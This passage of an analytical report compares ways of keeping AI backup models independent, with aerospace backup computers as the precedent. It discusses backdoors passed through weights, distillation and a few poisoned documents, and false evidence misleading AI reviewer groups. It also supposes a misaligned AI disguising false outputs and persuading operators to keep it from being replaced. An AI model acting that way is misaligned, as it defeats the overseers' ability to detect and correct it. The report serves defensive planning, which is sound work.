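A trait can also pass between models in more ways through ordinary prose than through numbers. Feng and colleagues discuss experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which teacher models with a preference, such as a favourite country or public figure, answered everyday requests. The preference still passed to models from other families after the researchers removed all visible references to its subject. Later investigation found faint clues in the answers that people and AI judges could often identify, so the transfer may not have depended on the hidden signal in Cloud and colleagues' theory.

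The prose experiments are the closer comparison for Olmo 3's Think model, which learned partly from Qwen 3's written answers. They suggest that the model could have acquired something harmful despite its separate base model, but not that it did.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the original effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on LoRA, a popular kind of adapter, and disappears when developers fine-tune all the weights. Feng and colleagues reply that the earlier tests used too little data. With about 26,000 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student named the cat 87% of the time if they trained only the smallest adapter, but 3% of the time if they trained every weight. With 500,000 lists, training every weight also passed on the preference strongly. This reply is convincing on the role of adapters,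 and it means a developer with a very large dataset shouldn't expect training every weight to protect a backup.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appeared only if the student had the same standing instructions during the test as in training. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal 97.9% of the time under its training instructions, but 13.0% with no instructions and 0.9% under a different set. Feng and colleagues kept the instructions the same, so their reply doesn't address this result. Nief and colleagues take the result as a sign that the effect is fragile, but it may matter more to testers than their other finding, because a compromised backup could pass a test that uses the wrong instructions.

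A trait can also affect a different kind of system. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained a student on numbers and used it to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator then drew the student's favourite animal more often. They also developed a way to look for such traits in a trained model's weights, and it identified the trait in nearly every student. The method is promising for developers who can inspect a backup's weights, but it has not yet been shown to work on complex hidden objectives.

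A more basic limitation is that known preventive methods require the developer to know which trait is being passed on, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026). Another method compares several datasets for the same task, but it works only if a minority of them carry the trait. Even then, it suppresses the trait's expression without preventing the student from learning it. A developer who doesn't train the backup on the main lineage's outputs avoids these difficulties.

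### Shared training data

Separately built lineages can also pick up the same backdoor from the same poisoned text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

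The 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the dataset, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. For the largest model, that would be about 416,000 of 260 billion tokens.

If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents to poison a model, then an attacker who has planted enough for a smaller model has also planted enough for a larger one. Two companies that collect the same web pages could then acquire the same backdoor, even if their models differ greatly in size. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data. In that case, a developer with 20 times as much text would be much harder to poison, and might be a good source of backups for a smaller developer's model.

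That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested. Developers filter the web and remove duplicates in their own ways, so a page that reaches one training set may not reach another. Current models also train on much more text. Olmo 3's pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 20 times the largest dataset Souly and colleagues used, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that scale. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the backdoors as simple ones designed to trigger low-stakes behaviour.

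The number of poisoned examples may matter less in other kinds of training. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reviews the conflicting evidence on whether clean data helps. Rando and Tramèr found that, in training on human preferences, poison had to make up at least about 5% of the data to produce a backdoor that worked on every kind of request. Schrodi and colleagues nearly stopped subliminal learning by taking a quarter of the data from a teacher without the trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*'s own experiments, however, students expressed the trait more often as clean data was added to a fixed set of poisoned examples. Diluting suspect data is therefore not a dependable way to make a backup safe.

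Using different data is safer but hard to arrange. Ghanem points out that companies typically train on overlapping public text, so a buyer who changes supplier is usually still exposed to this route. He suggests that suppliers disclose how far their data overlap. Researchers could also plant harmless marked text in public sources and see which models learn it. This would show whether a real poison could have reached both models.

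### Shared evidence at run time

A backup with clean weights and training data may still repeat the main model's mistake if both read the same false information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies this problem in groups of AI reviewers that vote on risky actions. In one example, the reviewers must decide whether to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, while network records and the database's own status show that it is in use. Three different models that rely on the monitoring service may all approve the deletion.

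He and Yu measure a group's protection by the smallest number of faulty sources that could mislead enough reviewers to get an action approved. If an action needs three approvals out of five, and three reviewers use the same faulty service, that number is one. Adding more reviewers can't raise it if three approvals are still enough. To raise it, the group needs separate sources of evidence or a stricter voting rule.

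A simulation in which one source was always corrupt illustrated the difference. The percentages are how often the group approved an unsafe action.

| Reviewers | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

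The results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are less decisive than they look. He and Yu used no language models. They programmed each simulated reviewer to accept corrupt evidence with a set probability, regardless of which model it was supposed to represent. If that probability is 0.94, at least two of three reviewers accept the evidence with probability 3 × 0.94² × 0.06 + 0.94³, or about 0.99. Real models might differ in how readily they accept a suspicious report. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks to test this but report no results from real models.

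The simulation also can't show that different models are unnecessary, because He and Yu left faults in the models themselves out of this comparison. If all three reviewers ran on a model with the same backdoor, the backdoor's trigger could mislead them even if they had separate evidence.

A standby that uses the same evidence as the main model can repeat its bad decisions after the switch. Operators who blame the main model might replace it with a sound backup, connect the backup to the same corrupt database, and get the same decisions. They would then at least have a reason to suspect the database. Using separate evidence could help them notice the problem earlier, since doing so raised the rate of disagreement among the simulated reviewers from about 26% to 91%.

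Inputs designed to mislead one model pose a similar problem, because they often fool others too. Ghanem lists this overlap among the effects of a shared lineage, so a separate base model should reduce the risk but not remove it.

### Which defence blocks which route

The table assesses four defences separately against each route. It assumes that developers can separate the models as completely as each column specifies. Many entries are inferences, since none of these experiments compared the four defences.

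| Route | Separate base model | Separate training data | No training on the other lineage's outputs | Separate inputs at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour in inherited weights | Blocks it | No effect if the backup starts from the compromised weights | No effect | Leaves it in place, but may keep one trigger from reaching both models |
| Traits in another model's outputs | Usually weakens it, less so for prose or token probabilities | Blocks it only if the data exclude those outputs | Blocks it, unless the outputs enter unnoticed through web text | Leaves the trait in place |
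| Poisoned documents | No effect if both bases learned from them | Blocks it | Prevents a poisoned model from teaching the backup, but not direct exposure | Leaves it in place, but may keep one trigger from reaching both models |
| False evidence at run time | Almost no effect in simulation, untested with real models | Probably little effect | Probably little effect | Blocks it if only one source is corrupt |
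| Inputs crafted to mislead models | Probably reduces it | May reduce it | May reduce it | Keeps one input from reaching both, but an attacker can target each in turn |

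## Dissimilar backups in rockets, spacecraft and aircraft

Since the 1970s, aerospace engineers have had to decide how different a backup computer should be from the one it replaces. They call two systems dissimilar if they do the same job with different hardware, different software or both. Inquiries and engineers' accounts record what happened when some of these backups were needed during real failures in flight.

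### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. Lions, who chaired the inquiry board, set out the causes in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measure its orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, taken almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. One unit was active, and the other was a hot standby that the main computer could switch to.

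The units' software included a routine that aligned them before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running until about 40 seconds into the flight so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay the same.

One value in the routine depended on horizontal velocity, which Ariane 5 built up five times faster than Ariane 4. The failure then took less than three seconds:

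1. About 36.7 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the standby unit tried to convert the value to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value was too large and caused an error.
2. The specification required a unit's processor to shut down after any such error, so the standby stopped.
3. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit hit the same error and stopped too, leaving the main computer with nothing to switch to.
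4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned too far across its direction of travel, and at 39 seconds aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

Neither unit was broken. Shutting down made sense for a random hardware fault, because a healthy spare could take over, but both units had this error. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause it but protected only four, partly to limit the processor's load and partly because they thought the other three could not grow too large.

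A realistic test would have exposed the mistake, but the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. In 1992 the project also decided to use simulated units in its full-flight tests, partly because the real ones should already have passed their own tests.

A different program in the standby might have saved the rocket, but only if its programmers had departed from the documents they were given. Those documents required the alignment routine to keep running after lift-off, omitted the new trajectory and required a shutdown after any error. Two teams that followed them could have made the same mistake separately, as Knight and Leveson's students did. The board recommended switching off the alignment routine at lift-off, testing real equipment with realistic data and making sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error. None of its 14 recommendations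 calls for a second program.

### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

The Space Shuttle's crew steered entirely through computers. In critical phases of flight, four of the five computers ran the same program, written by IBM, and could outvote one that failed. Tomayko (1988) reports in *Computers in Spaceflight* that, for aircraft controlled this way, the projected risk of loss from computer failure was three in a million flights with three computers and four in a billion with four. Adding one computer can reduce the risk 750-fold only if the computers fail independently, but an error in the shared program could stop all four at once.

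In *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, Chevers recounts that a review panel thought flying the Shuttle without a backup was an unnecessary risk. NASA could have paid an isolated team to write a complete second version of the Shuttle's program. Humphrey and Price explain in a companion paper that NASA considered this too expensive and chose to put a smaller program, written by a partly isolated team, in the fifth computer.

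Rockwell, which built the Shuttle, was responsible for the backup program. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) notes that the backup had a different operating system from IBM's primary program, but both used the same requirements, programming language, compiler and type of computer. According to Tomayko's history, Rockwell also produced the detailed requirements from which IBM wrote the primary program. Intermetrics, which wrote part of the backup, had also written the compiler for both programs. A mistake in the requirements or the compiler could therefore have affected all five computers.

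The Space Shuttle's backup software could complete an ascent or a return to Earth, control the vehicle in orbit and manage some onboard systems, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). Everything it needed fitted into the computer's memory at once, whereas the primary software had to load different programs for different phases of the flight.

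To be ready to take over, the backup followed the flight by reading the data that the primary computers requested from sensors and crew. It also received a small amount of timing data from the primary computers. It compared the four copies, checked that the values were reasonable and ignored data that arrived at the wrong time. The backup program sent no data to the primary computers, so bad data from a faulty backup could not affect them. Hardware also prevented the backup from sending commands on the flight-critical data lines until the crew engaged it, according to the crew training manual *DPS Familiarization 2102 Workbook*.

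The commander or the pilot could engage the backup by pressing a button on the hand controller. Designers had considered an automatic switch but abandoned it because a software fault could trigger it too early. A mistaken switch would have been serious because the crew could not return control to the primary computers. Waiting was also risky because the backup soon had only old information if the primary computers stopped fetching data. Astronauts therefore trained to decide quickly.

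Chevers describes two weaknesses in how NASA and Rockwell tested the backup. To save money, testers reused data from the primary program's tests. In one case, both programs gave nearly the same result and both were wrong. The testers then made some independent checks. Most tests also began from fairly normal flight conditions, although the crew would engage the backup only after a massive failure. Engineers therefore devised about 100 more severe cases and combined them into 37 test runs. Nearly all succeeded, and Chevers attributes the few failures to procedural errors or misunderstandings.

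The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reported that Space Shuttle crews had never engaged the backup in flight, 15 years after the first launch. NASA had planned to test it in orbit but dropped the test because the flight plan was full and confidence in the backup was high. Chevers took that decision as a compliment to the backup's developers. Because the test was dropped, the evidence that the backup could have rescued a crew comes from work on the ground.

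### The launch delay of 1981

NASA required that the backup not make the primary system less reliable, according to the agency's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*. This was difficult because the two programs scheduled tasks differently. The primary program interrupted less urgent tasks whenever a more urgent one came up, while the backup gave each task a fixed time slot. IBM had to change the primary program so that most of its repeating tasks ran on a regular schedule that the backup could follow.

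About 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first planned launch, on 10 April 1981, the crew and technicians couldn't start the backup. Garman, who worked on the Shuttle's software at NASA, traces the fault to the primary program, although people first suspected the backup because the primary computers had been running for almost 30 hours without trouble.

When the first primary computer started up, it used the current time to choose a starting time for its repeating tasks. The computers normally read the time from a queue of upcoming tasks, so that all four would use exactly the same value. At start-up, the queue should have been empty, in which case the first computer would use its own clock.

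About two years before the launch, programmers had added a routine that left an entry in the queue. A year later, they lengthened a delay in that routine to fix an unrelated problem, which moved the entry to a later time. The change gave the computer a 1-in-67 chance of treating its chosen starting time as already past. If that happened, it postponed nearly all its tasks by one cycle.

A few tasks didn't depend on the calculation and still ran on time, so their data reached the backup one cycle too early. The backup treated this data as a possible fault and stopped reading two of the four groups of lines that carried most of the flight-control data. Engineers cleared the problem by restarting the computers, and the Shuttle launched two days later. They found the exact cause about eight hours after launch. A similar failure had apparently occurred in a laboratory about four months earlier,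 but nobody had recognized its cause.

The backup therefore delayed the launch over an error that the primary computers could run with. Chevers is more favourable to the backup, arguing that it correctly detected a fault and that later analysis showed the mission could have flown safely anyway. But the launch team didn't have that analysis on the day, and few people would launch with a backup that would not start.

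Garman wrote that people on the project still disagreed about whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable overall. He later told Tomayko that they "probably did more damage to the system as a whole" by adding it. The backup added complexity, and he thought it also took pressure off the primary program's developers, who were no longer solely responsible for the crew's survival.

Humphrey and Price give the case for keeping the backup. NASA had expected to remove it after the test flights, but programmers kept changing the primary program and finding errors in it. According to Orr (2015), some errors that engineers found only after the software had flown could have caused the loss of the vehicle and its crew. This evidence doesn't settle the argument over keeping the backup, because nobody can rerun the programme without one and count the errors.

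### Airbus and Boeing flight controls

Modern airliners also pass the pilot's commands through computers. On an Airbus, either of two types of computer can do this. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris of Airbus, describes how the company made the two types dissimilar. The primary computers run the full set of functions. The secondary computers have a simpler specification, which puts less weight on passenger comfort and omits features such as the protections that keep a pilot from stalling the aircraft. On the A380, the two types use different processors, and different tools generate much of their software. *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture*, a university teaching summary, adds that Airbus used different programming languages for the two types.

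Each computer also has two channels, one that gives commands and one that checks them. The channels run different software on basically the same hardware design. If their results differ significantly, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. On the A340-600, one of four computers is enough to control the aircraft's pitch. Three would satisfy the safety requirements, but the fourth lets an airline fly the aircraft when one is out of order. The spares stay switched on and do other work, which helps expose hidden faults before the spares are needed.

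As the number of electronics suppliers fell, two teams working independently for Airbus became more likely to choose some of the same components. Airbus therefore had the teams agree to choose different ones.

Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which the dissimilar computers helped. An A320 lost both of its more capable computers when the air conditioning failed, because some contained a component that couldn't withstand the specified temperatures. On an A340, an unusual hardware fault temporarily disabled all three primary computers. These cases support using different components but provide little evidence for or against using different software, because neither failure began with a programming error.

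The fleet's overall record can't fill that gap. Safety rules call for a catastrophic failure rate of about one in a billion flight hours, and the Airbus aircraft with these controls had flown just over 40 million hours. Even at ten times that rate, the expected number of such failures would be only 0.4. Traverse and colleagues also note that the rules don't clearly require a design that can tolerate its own design errors, so Airbus did more than it had to.

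The flight computers on the Boeing 777 have more in common with one another. FlightGlobal reports that each of the three main computers has three sections, called lanes, with different microprocessors and separate power supplies, but all nine lanes do the same calculations. Ken Garlington, a Lockheed engineer, recalled in a 1996 online discussion that Boeing had compiled the same source code with three different compilers. If he remembered correctly, the design protects against a faulty chip or compiler but not against a mistake in the source code.

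He doubted that different code would have helped much, citing Knight and Leveson's work. Writing it would also have added to a job that was already late. Boeing delivered the final version of the key software 11 months later than it first promised, according to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995).

| System | What differed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 inertial units | Nothing in the design | Hardware, software and specification |
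| Shuttle primary and backup | Program, operating system and main contractor | Requirements, language, compiler and type of computer |
| Airbus primary and secondary computers | Processors, specifications, coding tools and software | Manufacturer of the aircraft and the language used to write specifications |
| Boeing 777 lanes | Processors, power supplies and reportedly compilers | Calculations and reportedly source code |

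### From flight computers to AI models

The closest AI equivalent of the 777's design would be to run the same weights on three makes of processor, each with different server software. This could keep a service running through a chip fault or a bug in one server program, but any backdoor in the weights would be present in all three. An AI service with two identical models could fail as Ariane did. If a request crashed the main model and the standby received the same request, both would stop.

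Airbus's experience with components also applies to AI lineages, which may share ancestry even if their developers never communicate. To avoid this, someone has to compare the developers' choices, which requires some contact between teams that are meant to be isolated. A list of each team's data sources and tools would probably be enough, without exchanging code or model outputs.

Both the Shuttle and Airbus used backups that were simpler and less capable than their primary systems, but a simple backup may grow more complex over time. The Shuttle's grew from about 12,000 words of computer memory for the landing tests to almost 100,000 for orbital flight, when it also had to navigate. It was still only about a quarter the size of the primary program. An AI fallback could grow in the same way if users kept asking it to cover more of the main model's work.

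Operators can also prepare for a switch as the Shuttle's engineers did. Operators would decide beforehand who may order the switch and whether it can be reversed, and test the backup under bad conditions, such as half-finished tasks, damaged records and a sudden rush of users. An automatic switch would be faster, but an attacker who could trigger a false alarm could then force everyone onto the weaker model.

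Other parts of aerospace practice are harder to transfer. An Airbus computer can compare two numbers and disconnect itself if they are too far apart, but two language models that are both working properly may answer the same question in different words, or disagree because the question has no single right answer. Flight computers also have a fixed set of functions, so engineers can write down what a backup must do and test it, while users of a general-purpose model keep finding new uses for it. A Shuttle crew would also notice a loss of control far sooner than users would notice a backdoor.

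The largest difference between flight software and AI systems is that flight software doesn't try to prevent its own replacement. The Shuttle backup's checks would catch an accidental error in one primary computer's data, but would not have caught the same plausible false value sent by all four. A misaligned AI system might deliberately make its false outputs plausible. Traverse and colleagues think that defences against ordinary failures also help against deliberate attacks. That is probably true of using different components, since an attacker has to find a weakness in each, but it is much less true of checks that assume errors are accidental.

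The switch may be the most useful part of the Shuttle's design against such a system, because separate electronic modules transferred control. An AI operator could similarly put the switch on equipment that the main model can't reach. Someone would still have to decide to use it, and a capable model might persuade them that nothing was wrong.

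## How much capability a backup keeps

A backup for a general-purpose AI model, unlike one for a flight computer, has no fixed list of functions to cover. Operators need to know how much of the main model's work an older or separately built model can take over, and that share shrinks as the main model improves.

### Earlier versions

The research institute Epoch AI measures the general ability of AI models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. One benchmark would not be enough because, according to Epoch AI, leading models reach the top of most benchmarks within one to three years. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

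For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve that converts a model's ECI into an expected score. In its simplest form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ECI, D is the ECI at which a model would score 50%, and s is the steepness of the curve.

The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. It puts the rate since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, up from about 8 before then.

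A stored model falls behind quickly, even if it was the best when its owner stored it. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median stay at the top of the index is about seven weeks. Suppose OpenAI had stored GPT-5 in August 2025 and needed it in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 167, so the backup would have been 17 points behind, or about 14 months of progress at the recent rate. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, and if the trend continued, the gap reached about 21 points by December.

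The effect of a 17-point drop depends on how hard the work is. On a benchmark with s = 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, it would lower a score of 99% to 95% and a score of 50% to 15%. The older model would still do nearly all the work that the newer one does easily, but it would fail at most of the work that the newer one can only just do.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows a similar pattern with real models. It compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 159 and GLM-5.2 has 152. This 7-point gap is less than half the gap between GPT-5 and Astra.

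| Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| Building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4% | 40.7% |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% |

The gap is small on questions with short answers and large on tasks that take many steps. Part of this difference may arise because CAISI keeps the program-rewriting test private, so no developer could have trained a model on it, whereas the mathematics and science questions are public. CAISI also switched off GPT-5.5's outer safeguards for these tests. Customers have to use the version with safeguards, which may refuse some security work, so they might lose less by switching to a backup than the hacking scores suggest.

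Newer models can also gain skills while a backup is in storage. The best score on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Independent versions with open weights

An operator who wants to hold a model from another lineage will usually have to choose one with open weights, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's top open model, meaning that the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resampled sets of scores.

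That test is lenient, and the lag would grow to six months if the open model's own estimated score had to be higher. The average gap was 8 ECI points, which also comes to more than six months at a rate of 14 or 15 points a year. Six months is therefore the safer number for planning. Even this may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

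*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures from a different index. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched the best closed model of 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because on this measure the lag of an unchanged model grows by one day every day. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. An operator who can't use Chinese models, or who expects a government to ban them, would therefore have a backup about three months further behind.

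The lag also varies with the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and its final result was level with that of a model almost seven months older.

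AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warns that its findings don't carry over to other capabilities. Still, other measurements fall in or near the same range. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

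### Moving prompts, tools and agents

These comparisons mostly test models under conditions that suit them. After an emergency switch, the backup would have to work with instructions, tools and agents tuned for the main model. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a test score as the result of four things: the model, its settings, the scoring method and the harness (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools). Its author bets that small changes to any of them would reorder the top five models on most benchmarks.

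CAISI found one such effect in its mathematics tests, which it ran with a prompt from Z.ai that specified how to set out an answer. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differed by less than two percentage points on each of these tests, so a customer who switched from one to the other could lose more from a badly matched prompt than from using the weaker model.

The same problem can arise between two models from one company. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's advice that prompts written for its earlier models are often "too prescriptive" for Fable 5, and that developers should consider removing them. A developer who follows this advice but later has to return to an earlier model will want the old prompts, so it makes sense to store them with the backup.

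Some software moves between models more easily. The security company Hacktron ran eight models, one at a time, in the harness it uses to look for flaws in code. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini report in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that the open models were only slightly worse than the best closed ones at finding 15 known flaws in a small web application. But Hacktron sells the harness, and the test didn't measure how much better each model would have done with software designed for it.

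Automatic switching already happens on a small scale. When a safety filter stops a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's service sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this in about 8% of tasks and scored Fable 5 only 5.7% higher than Opus 4.8 on its index, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. This kind of switch is about the easiest possible, since one company runs both models and planned the change.

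### What a second lineage costs

The table gives the estimated cost of renting processors for three training runs, at $2 an hour. The Olmo 3 figure is based on its 56-day training schedule. The other two are based on Epoch AI's estimates of the number of calculations, which it labels "likely" for Kimi K2.5 and "speculative" for GPT-5. Both figures also assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, about 40% of its rated maximum.

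| Model | Calculations | H100 hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think (32B) | Not used | 1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 million | $8 million |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 46 million | $92 million |

The real cost of a lineage is higher, because these sums leave out staff, data, experiments and failed runs. No frontier developer has published a full account of those costs.

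A backup that only has to reach a fixed level of capability soon becomes cheaper to build. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less computing each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, renting the computing for a model as good as GPT-5 would cost about $15 million after one year and $2.6 million after two, down from $92 million. An operator who wants to stay a fixed distance behind the frontier doesn't get this saving, because the capability the backup must reach keeps rising.

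Kimi K2.5 scored 148, almost as high as GPT-5, less than six months later and with an estimated one-eleventh of GPT-5's computing. This is much faster than the general trend. The estimate for GPT-5 may be too high, or Moonshot may have saved effort by distilling Anthropic's models, as Anthropic alleges. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has made the same accusation. If distillation is how some developers keep up with so little computing, their models have the shared ancestry that a backup is supposed to avoid.

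Storing a model costs very little compared with keeping hardware ready to run it. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and would fit on an ordinary disk. A report on open models by the browser maker Mozilla, described in the same article, lists 64 or more processors for running K3. Keeping 64 idle for a year would cost about $1.1 million at $2 an hour each, and the newest processors rent for more. That would provide one working installation. Developers don't publish what it would cost to hold enough spare processors for a whole service.

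Smaller models need less hardware but are less capable. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 below. A compressed version of Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on one Nvidia B300 processor. The full model has an ECI of 150, the same as GPT-5 had eleven months earlier, though the compressed version may do slightly worse. An operator with few users and modest needs may already be able to afford a warm standby.

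The operator would also have to do work that a closed supplier normally does. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* lists infrastructure, cybersecurity, software updates and legal compliance among the duties of anyone who runs an open model.

### Refreshing the backup

Operators can narrow the capability gap by replacing the backup more often. But each new version from the same lineage exposes the backup to weights, files and usually people from the main system, and any of them could carry a compromise.

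If the frontier gains g points a year and operators refresh the backup n times a year, the backup trails the frontier by an average of g/(2n) points. If each refresh independently has a probability p of introducing a compromise, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses g = 14.5 and an illustrative p of 1%.

| Refreshes a year | Largest gap (ECI points) | Average gap | Chance of at least one compromise |
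|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.9% |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 11.4% |

Moving from yearly to quarterly refreshes recovers 5.4 points on average and adds about three percentage points of risk. Moving from quarterly to monthly recovers only another 1.2 points and adds more than seven percentage points of risk. The calculation understates the risk of frequent refreshes, because a backdoor already in the main model's weights would certainly pass to the backup at the next refresh, and a long dwell time gives it more chances to do so. Faster progress makes the choice harder, since operators could refresh about half as often for the same average gap when the frontier gained 8 points a year.

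An independent version avoids much of this trade-off, because its developer can improve it without touching the main lineage. Its average gap needn't be much larger either, since open models trailed the frontier by 8 points in early 2026, compared with 7.3 points for an earlier version that the operator refreshes once a year. But the operator would have to keep adopting the newest open model and check each time that its developer had not trained it on the main model's outputs.

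### Whether a weaker backup is enough

Supporters of weaker backups argue that critical tasks are often not difficult. A hospital that uses a model to sort messages or check doses against a table doesn't need the best model, and could return to an older one without much harm. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* similarly argues that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage appears in long or difficult work. A weaker model can also help in an emergency. During the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

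The objection is that people hand over more work as models become able to do it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 wrote a working operating system in eight days by coordinating over 1,000 subordinate agents. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a test of long programming jobs, compared with 56.3% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. A company that relied on everything Fable 5.2 could do on such a test would lose at least 19% of that work by going back one version. Dependence can also form quickly, since some users already missed Fable 5 when it was withdrawn in June after three days.

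Some critical tasks become harder even if the user's needs stay the same. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A model that defended a network well in 2025 may be too weak against attackers using 2026 models. Checking a dose against a table doesn't get harder in this way, so an old backup can remain adequate for that task for years.

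A weaker backup is therefore a good choice for work with a fixed standard but a poor choice for work against opponents who keep improving. Many tasks fall between these two kinds, growing because the main model allows them to. For these tasks, operators can keep a backup adequate by giving the main model only work that the backup has also passed tests on, but this leaves some of the newer model's ability unused.

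## AI services that were withdrawn, rolled back or compromised

Since 2024, several AI services have broken, changed for the worse or lost a model at short notice. These cases provide some evidence of how backups work in practice, because they show what people fell back on and whether it came from the same lineage as the model they had lost. But there are few such cases, and most public information about them comes from the companies involved, which choose what to disclose and have reasons to make a recovery look orderly.

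### Two rollbacks at OpenAI

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users nonsensical answers. OpenAI later explained that an update had introduced a bug in the step that selects the numbers representing tokens. On certain processor configurations, the software that ran the model calculated these numbers slightly wrong. Engineers corrected the software, and OpenAI declared the incident resolved the next morning.

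The fault was in the software that ran GPT-4, not in its weights. A backup copy of the weights would have produced the same nonsense on the same software and processors. Even a model from another lineage might have failed if OpenAI had run it with the same faulty code. The most useful backup for this failure was an older copy of the server software, on which the original weights would have worked.

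An update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI blamed changes in post-training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery. On 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

The replacement was an earlier version of the same lineage. The rollback worked because OpenAI knew which update was to blame and had released it only three days before. Users lost little more than what the update had added. They had also noticed the flattery themselves, but would have had no sign of a backdoor in the same update.

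### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

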